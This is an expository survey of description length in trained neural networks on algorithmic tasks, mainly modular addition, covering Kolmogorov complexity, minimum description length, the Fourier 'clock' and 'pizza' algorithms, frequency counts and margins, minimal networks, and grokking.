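# How far trained neural networks are from shortest-description solutions on algorithmic tasks

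## Shortest descriptions and how a trained network can be compared with one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Algorithmic tasks, such as adding numbers, sorting a list, or finding the parity of a string of 0s and 1s (whether it holds an odd number of 1s), follow exact rules that fit in a line or two of code. Most tasks that people train networks on, such as recognising faces or continuing a text, have no exact rule that anyone could write down. On an algorithmic task, one can therefore ask how much longer the trained network's solution is than the shortest one anyone has written.

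According to an old idea about learning, of all the rules that fit some examples, the one with the shortest description is the most likely to be correct on new cases. If training favours rules with short descriptions, that would help explain why networks generalise, meaning that they answer correctly on inputs absent from their training. Several arguments in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, rely on the stronger assumption that training selects whatever has the shortest description. Testing either claim requires a definition of "shortest" and a way to apply it to a network.

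### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces it. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, so that sequence has very low complexity. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that spells out every bit. Similarly, the complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently in the 1960s, Solomonoff as part of a theory of prediction.

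The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the language, but the invariance theorem says that the shortest lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, whatever the object. This is because adding a B-interpreter written in language A to the front of a program in language B turns it into a program in A, so the constant is roughly the length of an interpreter. The constant hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but it can dominate the length for a small object, and Grünwald counts this among the reasons why the ideal theory has no direct practical use.

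The rules of algorithmic tasks are so short that the choice of language can noticeably change their length. A general-purpose language could use the single character @ to mean "add modulo 113", and modular addition would then take about 8 bits to write. A difference of a few dozen bits between two short programs therefore means little, but a thousandfold difference in size between a program and a network is harder to attribute to the choice of language.

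There is also no program that computes K for every object. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this with a short argument modelled on Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number not nameable in under ten words" names that number in nine. Suppose a program did compute K. For any n, a second program could then search through the whole numbers in order and stop at the first whose complexity is at least 2n. This second program is a description of the number it finds, and it consists of c bits of fixed code plus the number n, which takes at most n bits to write. So the number has complexity at most n + c and also at least 2n, which is impossible when n exceeds c.

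We can still find upper limits on an object's Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes the standard procedure, which runs every program up to a certain length for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has produced the object, then raises t and repeats. The recorded length never increases and eventually reaches the true value. But in general nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt with the right output. No computable procedure converges to the true value from below, although people can work out the exact value for some small objects. Any working code for a task therefore gives an upper limit on the task's complexity, and the "shortest" solution is nearly always the shortest one known.

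### The two-part sum and the terms of training

A learner has data to fit and no direct view of the function behind them. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, extends the idea of a short description to this situation. Of the hypotheses H that might explain data D, one chooses the H with the smallest sum

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data with the hypothesis in hand. If H gives probabilities, the data term is −log₂ P(D|H): confident correct predictions cost almost nothing, and surprises are expensive. A more complicated hypothesis is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it costs to write down.

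Unlike the data term, the model term has no natural definition, because, as Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another. For networks, counting the bits in a weight first requires rounding it to a finite number of digits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the chosen precision shifts the balance between the two terms.

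They prefer a prequential code, which transmits no weights. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the inputs, the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits the answers in blocks, coding each block with the predictions of a network trained on the blocks before it. The receiver repeats the training on the decoded answers and ends up with the same final network. Yang and colleagues calculate the model's description length by taking the total length of this code and subtracting the length the final network would have needed to encode the same answers.

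Ordinary training reduces the data term. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses a random batch of examples at each step, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. The usual error is the cross-entropy loss. The network produces a score for every possible answer, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over examples. With base-2 logarithms, the total over the examples is exactly the data term, L(D|H).

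Nothing in that loss corresponds to L(H). The closest common technique is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. It therefore penalises large weights, regardless of how long their description is. Weight decay also counteracts training's tendency to enlarge the margin, which is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong one. A program that simply returns the answer needs no margin, but cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow and never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent tends to keep enlarging the scores long after every answer is correct.

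### Function, algorithm, weights

One can describe a trained network at three levels: the function that maps inputs to outputs, the algorithm that computes this function, and the weights, which are the numbers that implement the algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction for studying brains. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

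K(f) depends only on the function f, so it is the same whichever program computes f. If a task has finitely many inputs and a network answers all of them correctly, the network computes the same function as the one-line rule, and comparing the two functions shows no gap. Any excess of the network's description over the shortest known one therefore lies entirely in how the network computes the function.

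This comparison assumes that "function" means the answer the network picks for each input. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the function as the map from inputs to scores, under which two networks that always agree on the answer can still compute different functions. The comparison also assumes that the task is finite. Parity is defined for strings of every length, so a network that is right on all strings of up to 40 digits may fail at 50. If it does, it has learned a function other than parity.

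The algorithm is the hardest of these levels to define. *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes looking for solutions made of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, since a piece that took every input could be a lookup table. But this does not define what counts as one piece. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, one with repeated subtraction and one with a single remainder operation. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is a way to compute a remainder, but the reverse does not hold. The two versions are neither the same algorithm nor separate ones, and the number of steps depends on which version the reader is counting.

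A further problem is that a trained network can match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They tested two different algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. They used the usual causal test, in which researchers change the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If a network with six hidden neurons allows several interpretations, then the algorithm attributed to a larger network is partly the interpreter's choice.

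### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to store, so the complete table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The expression (a+b)%113 gives every answer in the table and has nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character.

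Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. A transformer is a network that handles a sequence of symbols and uses an operation called attention to move information between positions. Theirs had one layer and a width of 128, and its weights divide up as follows:

- 114 × 128 = 14,592 to represent the input symbols (113 numbers and an equals sign), and 3 × 128 = 384 for their positions;
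- 4 × 4 × 128 × 32 = 65,536 in the four attention heads;
- 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 into and out of 512 hidden units;
- 128 × 113 = 14,464 to produce the output scores.

This makes 226,048 weights, leaving aside a few hundred possible offsets. At 32 bits each they come to 7.23 million bits.

The algorithm is a level of description between the expression and the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as angles at five frequencies and adds the angles. A line of Python that does the same and picks the best-scoring answer takes 81 characters, if a cosine function is already available.

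| What one writes down | Bits |
|---|---|
| The expression (a+b)%113 | 72 |
| The network's procedure as a line of code | about 650 |
| The table of all answers | about 87,000 |
| The network's weights at 32 bits each | about 7,230,000 |

The code in the table leaves out the Python interpreter, just as the weights leave out the software that runs a transformer. No one has shown that 72 bits is the minimum, which would require ruling out about 4.7 × 10²¹ shorter bit strings, some of which may be programs that never halt.

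On these figures, the MDL sum is oddly much larger for a network that has found the rule than for a lookup table. Uniform guessing needs no bits for the model and 87,000 for the data. The lookup table needs 87,000 for the model and none for the data, so it compresses nothing. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about memorisation in general. The expression needs 72 bits in total. The network's data term is negligible. Its loss on pairs outside the training set was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which, taken in natural logarithms, amounts to about 0.003 bits over all of those pairs together. That loss would correspond to a margin of about 20 if all the wrong answers scored equally. But the network's model term is 83 times the size of the table. The sensible conclusion is that 32 bits per weight is a very poor code for what the network contains.

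The same weights also have a much shorter description. Training here used all the examples at every step, so the starting weights, the choice of training pairs and the procedure determine the result. On a machine that repeats its arithmetic exactly, a training script with a fixed random seed would reproduce every digit of the weights, and the script would be only a few thousand characters long, or some tens of thousands of bits. The same script, stopped early, would produce a network that had only memorised its training pairs, and that network's description would be just as short. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore does not show which kind of solution they implement.

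The ratio of 7.23 million to 72 also compares weights with a line of code. A fair comparison of weights uses the same encoding to measure the trained network and a hand-built one, whose weights a person or a program has set directly to solve the task. Shaw and colleagues did this for parity. The weights they set with a compiler took about 870 bits to encode, while the weights that training reached from a random start took 2.8 million.

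### What researchers measure instead

Since K itself is out of reach, researchers rely on substitutes, and each has a blind spot.

Compressed weights come closest to the definition, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that regenerates the network. But much of what the weights store is noise left over from their random start and from chance variation in training, and a file compressor has to keep all of it. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify and round the weights as far as the loss allows before compressing them, which gives figures 30 to 40 times better than naive methods. The result is still an upper limit, and it misses any regularity that the compressor does not detect, such as the 72-bit rule.

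A parameter count is the easiest number to obtain, but it ignores how much information each weight holds. In a simple model, a weight with range λ and precision δ carries log₂(λ/δ) bits, which may be close to zero. With unlimited precision, the count becomes meaningless because a single real number can hold an infinite amount of information.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a link between K and weight norm, the overall size of the weights. For transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and have weights of fixed precision, the smallest possible norm of a network that computes f approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f), in units set by the precision, as K(f) grows. At fixed precision every non-zero weight adds at least a set amount to the norm, so a small norm means few non-zero weights. The logarithm comes from having to record where those weights are. The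 theorem concerns the smallest norm that any such network could have, which may be far below the norm that training reaches. DeMoss and colleagues also observed in their experiments that small weights can store a good deal of information in their fine digits.

One can also count the parts of the algorithm, such as frequencies, rules or attention heads. This is often the most informative measure for a human reader, but it leaves out how many bits each part takes. The count may also depend on how the network is interpreted, since Méloux and colleagues found that the same network can have more than one interpretation.

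Finally, description length can be measured as program length in a restricted language, such as one in which every program translates directly into a transformer. If the language is limited enough, a computer can find the shortest program with certainty. But some regular objects will have no short description in such a language, as Grünwald explains for restricted codes in general. For example, a language without a remainder operation would make addition modulo 113 look more complicated than it is.

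## Modular addition: the algorithm networks learn

A transformer has no remainder operation, so it has to build the wrap-around in addition modulo 113 from addition, multiplication by fixed weights, a few simple nonlinear functions, and attention, which combines positions. Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how their trained network does this. Their account and the disputes that followed it let us estimate how much of the network's excess description length comes from missing operations, how much from the pull toward large margins, and how much from neither.

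### Adding angles

Numbers on a circle wrap around automatically, like the hours on a clock face. The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed on a circle so that each step of 1 turns through f/113 of a full circle, where the whole number f is the frequency. Frequencies f and 113 − f give mirror images, which leaves 56 different ones. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step is 44.6 degrees, which puts 100 at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the position of 37, or 100 + 50 − 113.

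The computation runs as follows:

1. The embedding, a matrix that turns each input symbol into a list of 128 numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of the symbol's angle at each frequency.
2. Attention and the hidden layer combine the two inputs using the identities cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle of a+b.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πf(a+b−c)/113), the cosine of the angle between a+b and c. The cosine and sine of c's own angle are constants, so this step needs only fixed multiplications.
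4. The output weights add these cosines over the five frequencies, and the candidate with the largest total is the answer.

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A wrong answer can score almost as high at one frequency, but it then usually scores much lower at another. For 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, the candidate 45 lies only 3.2 degrees from 37 at frequency 14 and scores 0.9985, but at frequency 35 it lies almost opposite and scores −0.99.

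Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights. The matrix that maps the 512 hidden units to the 113 scores is within 0.55% of one built from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with the fitted sum of cosines cut the loss on unseen pairs by about 80%. So the part of the scores that the formula leaves out takes extra bits to describe and makes the predictions slightly worse.

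### Clock and pizza

Step 2 is the hard one because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A standard hidden unit is a ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it cannot do this multiplication. Attention can multiply because it scales one computed quantity by another.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at equal weights. They called the method of Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and found that the networks with fixed attention used a different one, which they called the "pizza".

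A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same a+b have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network must identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. The line's angle is half that of a+b, so the network must double it. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value.

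The resulting score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πf(a−b)/p)|, where p is the modulus. This factor is close to zero when a and b lie on almost opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and barely favours any answer. A single circle is therefore unreliable, but different circles fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%.

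Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. The networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. This suggests that small changes to the architecture can lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same task.

Later evidence largely undermines the distinction between the clock and the pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks, including the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the hidden units that share a frequency as a group. In both models, two directions account for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to those units, and the points fill the same flat disc, the pizza's shape. The researchers conclude that the pure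 clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Only networks that receive a and b through separate weights produced a different shape. In those networks, the two circles stay separate and form a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened projection of that torus.

This conflicts with the claim that attention does the multiplication, but both groups find the sum of cosines at the output. The difference matters little for description length because both methods need the same circles, the same output formula and a similar amount of code.

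### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then a number's remainders modulo those factors determine its remainder modulo the product. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

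Modulo 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats every 6 steps, so a unit that uses it responds only to the remainder modulo 6. Modulo a prime such as 113, no cosine repeats exactly in fewer than 113 steps, but one of frequency 14 almost repeats every 8, which is why 37 and 45 were so hard to tell apart above. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that a unit responds to almost equally an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set, and the right answer is the only number near the middle of all of them.

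They prove that units with sinusoidal inputs are active only on approximate cosets, or on combinations of them in later layers. Every sinusoidal function meets their definition, as they note in the proof, so this result is less informative than it sounds. Their experiments matter more because they show that the units really are sinusoidal. They trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks of plain layers, without attention) with one to four layers, using a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays and ten random starts per setting. Replacing the units' inputs with fitted sine waves usually left accuracy at 100%. In deeper transformers, the fit after the first layer also needed terms in a+b.

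The same work explains some of the stranger networks that Zhong and colleagues reported. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had embeddings that looked circular, and the rest showed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues found that the loops appear when one plots components of different frequencies against each other, and that plotting components of the same frequency gives circles.

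Composite moduli test whether training tends to find the simpler solution, because they allow an exact decomposition. Modulo 66, frequencies that give exact remainders appeared more often than others, and networks used fewer units for some of them. But modulo 91, across 100,000 random starts, each frequency appeared about equally often, as it did for the prime 89. The frequencies used in the textbook method were no more common than the rest. McCracken and colleagues say this observation led them to the approximate version.

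"Universal algorithm" therefore refers to a template in which a network takes a modest number of more or less random frequencies, builds sinusoidal units for each, and adds up their outputs. Both clocks and pizzas fit this template, and the team conjectures that something similar holds for other groups, including permutations. The length of a given network's description depends on the details the template leaves open, above all the number of frequencies.

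### Why several frequencies when one is enough

In exact arithmetic, a single clock frequency always gives the right answer. But the right answer scores 1 and the next-best answer scores cos(2π/113), a margin of 0.0015, so any noise larger than that can change the result.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) shows this in a trained recurrent network, which reads the symbols one at a time and updates an internal state. The network learned addition modulo 113 with six frequencies, and other runs used up to eight. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or more. Removing frequencies one after another left accuracy at 100% after two, 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four and 6.2% after five. The one remaining frequency would have been enough if its cosines had been exact, but the fitted cosines were off by up to 1.7%, about ten times the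 available margin.

Adding frequencies quickly increases the margin. If the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores 2.59, so the margin is 2.41. A single frequency with five times the weight would give a margin of 0.008.

McCracken and colleagues have a theorem on how many frequencies are enough. Suppose m frequencies are drawn at random for a modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

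m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, a success probability ρ of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 + 3.22 = 12.67 and the denominator is 2.45, so m must exceed 5.18. This means at least six frequencies and a margin above 0.6. Transformers of the kind Nanda and colleagues studied have three to eight frequencies.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because ρ and δ are free choices. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the predicted number of frequencies from four to eight, which covers most of the observed range. McCracken and colleagues concede that it is unclear which values describe a real network. Their proof is also heuristic, since it replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller and so overstates the separation. Their prediction that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus is better supported. They tested it on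 moduli up to 4,999 for perceptrons and 4,013 for transformers, including primes and powers of two, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well.

The theorem shows how many frequencies give a reasonable margin, but not that training will stop at that number. Networks learn all (p−1)/2 frequencies when their inputs are one-hot (113 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the position of the symbol) and go straight into a single hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues trace the explanation to two earlier results. Andrey Gromov constructed a solution that uses all of these frequencies for units that square their input, and Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that it has the largest possible margin.

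Using all 56 frequencies is so effective because their cosines sum to 56 for the right answer and to exactly −½ for each of the 112 wrong answers. Every wrong answer scores equally far below the right one, so no strength is wasted on widening the gap to some wrong answers while another stays close. Since training tends to keep enlarging the margin, a network with no other constraint should end up using all 56 frequencies.

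Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. A typical embedding has 128 dimensions and 56 frequencies need only 112, so lack of room does not explain the reduction. A rough calculation of weight size suggests an explanation. A frequency's strength in the output is a product of weights from successive layers. If a strength of A is spread evenly over L layers, each contributes A^(1/L), and the squared weights add up to L × A^(2/L). The table applies this to a target margin of 20.

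| Frequencies | Margin at strength 1 | Strength of each for a margin of 20 | Squared weights, two layers | Squared weights, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 12,900 | 25,900 | 1,650 |
| 5 (those of Nanda and colleagues) | 2.41 | 8.3 | 83 | 61 |
| 56 | 56.5 | 0.35 | 40 | 84 |

With two layers of weights, as in the one-hot networks, using all 56 frequencies gives the smallest weight size. With a third layer, five frequencies give a smaller weight size than 56. The estimate correctly places this switch between two and three layers, but it is only a candidate explanation because it ignores the weights needed to build cosines out of ReLUs. In both columns, the single frequency, which has the shortest description, has by far the largest weight size.

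### The shortest networks for the task

One benchmark at the level of weights is the size of the smallest network that can do modular addition. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two hidden units are enough if they compute sines. The networks receive the sum of the one-hot inputs, and the theorem covers sums of any fixed number of terms.

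For two terms, two hidden units can implement a clock with a single frequency. Let x be 2π(a+b)/113. One hidden unit gives each input number i the weight 2πi/113, so its output is sin x. The other adds π/4 to every weight, which adds π/2 over the two inputs, so its output is sin(x + π/2) = cos x. The output weights for candidate c are the sine and cosine of 2πc/113, so the score is cos(2π(a+b−c)/113).

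The network has 2 × 113 weights into the hidden units and 2 × 113 out of them, 452 in total. The trained transformer has 226,048, so at equal precision its weights take up 500 times as many bits. The small margin limits how coarsely the network's weights can be rounded, but 12 bits per weight are enough to get every pair right. At that precision the weights take up about 5,400 bits, a sixteenth of the size of the table of answers. A short loop could generate all the weights, so their shortest description is smaller still.

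Huang and Li also show that a ReLU network without offsets needs at least (m−p)/(p+2) hidden units to add m terms modulo p. They describe this as a sharp gap between the two kinds of unit, and for long sums it is. For m = 2 and p = 113, however, the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the width. With p = 113, it rules out a width of two only when the sum has more than 343 terms.

They also prove that no such ReLU network can be right for two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without offsets by a positive number multiplies all its scores by that number, which leaves their order unchanged. An input of five 1s therefore gets the same answer as an input of six 1s, although the sums differ. A sine network with offsets needs only two units to handle all lengths.

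A small ReLU network can add two terms modulo 113 exactly. Its three hidden units have the values a+b, ReLU(a+b−112) and ReLU(a+b−113). The first minus 113 times the second plus 113 times the third gives a value t. For sums up to 112, t equals a+b. From 113 on, the last two units differ by exactly 1, so t equals a+b−113. If each candidate answer c is given the score 2ct − c², t scores highest by a margin of 1. The network has 794 parameters, including biases.

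This solution is close to a direct translation of the rule "subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more", but training does not find it because it needs such large weights. As the sum goes from 112 to 113, t has to fall from 112 to 0, and achieving a margin of 1 takes output weights of up to 25,000. On a circle, 112 and 0 are neighbours, so no jump is needed.

These constructions can be used to split the 500-fold gap roughly into three factors. The example pizza circuit in Zhong and colleagues' paper uses four absolute values, or eight ReLUs, for each frequency. The sine network uses two units, so using ReLUs instead of sines multiplies the size by four. Using five frequencies instead of one to increase the margin multiplies it by another five, which brings the network to 40 hidden units and 9,040 weights. The trained transformer is another 25 times larger because of its embedding, attention heads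 and 512-unit hidden layer, whose sizes the researchers fixed before training. The 40-unit network is only an estimate, because the absolute values approximate the cosine and five such circuits might fail on a few pairs.

Training results also depend on the operations built into a network. Huang and Li trained matched networks with sine and ReLU units on sums of several terms. The sine networks generalised better throughout and stayed nearly perfect on sums much longer than those in training, while the ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

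### The cost of arbitrary choices

A description of the trained network must include which five frequencies it uses, even though the choice makes no difference to the function. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so the choice takes log₂ 3,819,816 ≈ 22 bits. That is almost a third of the length of the expression (a+b)%113, which is 72 bits.

Few of the 22 bits contribute to the margin either. By the formula of McCracken and colleagues, about 88% of random sets of five frequencies have a margin above δ = 0.1, so restricting the choice to those sets takes only about 0.2 bits. A set that is easy to describe can still fall below that threshold. The frequencies 1 to 5 have a margin of only 0.085, because all five waves change slowly and none separates neighbouring numbers.

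The remaining bits describe features of the trained network that depend on its random initial weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) analysed early training in a network with one hidden layer and small initial weights, and found that the frequencies within each hidden unit grow almost independently of one another. The initial weights determine which frequency starts growing rapidly first and dominates the unit. Weight decay shrinks the units in which no frequency does so soon enough.

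The units add more arbitrary detail than the frequencies do. In the model of McCracken and colleagues, each unit has a frequency, a shift for each of the two inputs, and a strength. With 8 bits for the strength, a unit takes about 27 bits, so 512 units take about 14,000. Describing the network as sinusoidal units is therefore about 500 times shorter than listing the raw weights, and shorter than the table of answers. Most of those bits still describe one arbitrary arrangement among a great many that would work equally well.

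Estimates like these depend on finding the right coordinates for analysing the network, as modular multiplication shows. Analyses of networks trained on a × b modulo a prime found that all frequencies were present, and multiplication seemed to need a messier algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms, modulo 112. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of size, the paper's one-layer transformer has only a few frequencies, as with addition, and its units group cleanly by frequency. The weights are the same in either ordering, but counting frequencies in the usual ordering would have greatly overstated the length of the algorithm.

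## Grokking: how a network's description length changes during training

Early in training, the modular-addition networks described above get their training pairs right and nearly all other pairs wrong. They come to rely on adding angles around circles later, often thousands of steps later, in a change called grokking. Because the same network goes from something like a lookup table to something like a rule, researchers can measure its description length during training and check whether it shrinks.

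### From a table to a rule

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small tables that follow an exact rule and held out part of each table for testing. In some runs, test accuracy stayed near chance well after the network had fitted its training examples, then rose to 100%. With smaller training sets, networks needed more training before test accuracy rose.

The delay between fitting the training data and generalising can be long, and it varies widely between runs. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. All 30 fitted their training pairs within 250 steps. One never generalised, and the other 29 reached 95% test accuracy after 6,500 to 21,000 steps.

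The network changes more gradually than the jump in accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues divided the change into memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up, and split the network's scores into the part at the key frequencies and everything else. During circuit formation, the loss calculated from the key frequencies alone falls. During clean-up, the loss calculated without them rises, because the memorised answers are disappearing. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, the network reached 95% test accuracy about 2,000 steps after the cosine circuit was half formed and about 1,000 steps after the clean-up was half done. For a while, the network contains much of the rule but still gets most test pairs wrong, because the memorised part of its scores outweighs the part produced by the rule.

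### Why the rule displaces the table

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why training keeps changing a network that has already memorised its training pairs. Cross-entropy pushes the network toward larger scores, which conflicts with weight decay's push toward smaller weights. Suppose the network contains one circuit that memorises and another that follows the rule. If the rule-following circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit shrink. If the rule-following circuit also develops more slowly, the result is grokking.

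They tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength. The generalising table never grew when it was less efficient than the other, and test loss fell immediately when both tables grew at the same speed.

The account also explains why the amount of data matters. Memorising each new training pair requires a larger weight norm, whereas the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random answers, which they can only memorise, and others on enough data that almost only the trigonometric circuit remained. The norm needed for a given score rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others. There should therefore be a critical training-set size below which memorising needs a smaller norm than the rule does. They predicted that a network that had already learned the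 rule would lose it if training continued on too few pairs, and it did. Test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero below a certain size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay. Close to the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy, apparently because the two circuits needed similar norms.

A learner that minimised description length would choose the rule over memorisation once it had 11 training pairs, because 11 answers at 6.82 bits each take more space than the 72-bit expression (a+b)%113. The 200 runs used between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, which the researchers put slightly above the critical size. A list of 1,500 answers takes about 10,200 bits, so the rule requires roughly as much weight norm in the transformer as 10,000 bits of memorised answers. For training sets between about a dozen pairs and well over a thousand, weight decay favours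 memorisation, while the rule has the shorter description.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call their account incomplete for this reason and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. In an example from Mehendale and Chopra, a multilayer perceptron trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay, slightly sooner than with the strongest weight decay they compared.

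### Compressing the network as it trains

DeMoss and colleagues measured description length more directly. They trained transformers on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113: one-layer networks on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication, and two-layer networks on 30% for subtraction and division. Throughout training, they compressed copies of the weights as follows:

1. They used the singular value decomposition to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength, and dropped the weakest. A matrix with m rows and n columns has mn entries, whereas k patterns take about k(m+n) numbers, so this saves space when k is small.
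2. They rounded the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. They compressed the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor.

A search over cut-offs and grid spacings then found the smallest file for which the loss stayed within a set distance ε of the original.

The compressed size of networks trained with regularisation (weight decay, or any other pressure toward simpler weights) rose as they memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high for the rest of training. The networks with the smallest compressed size were trained with weight decay, random noise on the weights, and a penalty on spectral entropy, which is high when many of a matrix's singular values are similarly large.

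The rise and fall appears only with a fairly good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 to the raw weights, the curve was almost flat and more than ten times as high. Rounding without the first step gave files about twice as large, and it did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks with weight decay alone.

### Where the measures disagree

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) measures how nonlinear a network's outputs are, without examining its weights. The method moves in a straight line from one input to another and checks whether the outputs also change in a straight line. Inputs that pass this test can share one linear formula. The linear mapping number estimates how many such formulas the network needs. If the inputs fall into c equal groups with one formula each, the number is c. For addition modulo 31, the linear mapping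 number fell steadily between memorisation, at about step 200, and generalisation, at about step 7,600.

When the network learned to apply XOR digit by digit to two five-digit binary numbers, the same measure rose again after the network had generalised. It went from about 15 (5 × 3) to about 20 (5 × 4) before falling. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between treating the digit pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as one case, which gives three cases per digit, and treating them as two, which gives four. They did not examine the network's internals to check this. If they are right, a network can temporarily move to a longer solution after finding a shorter one that works.

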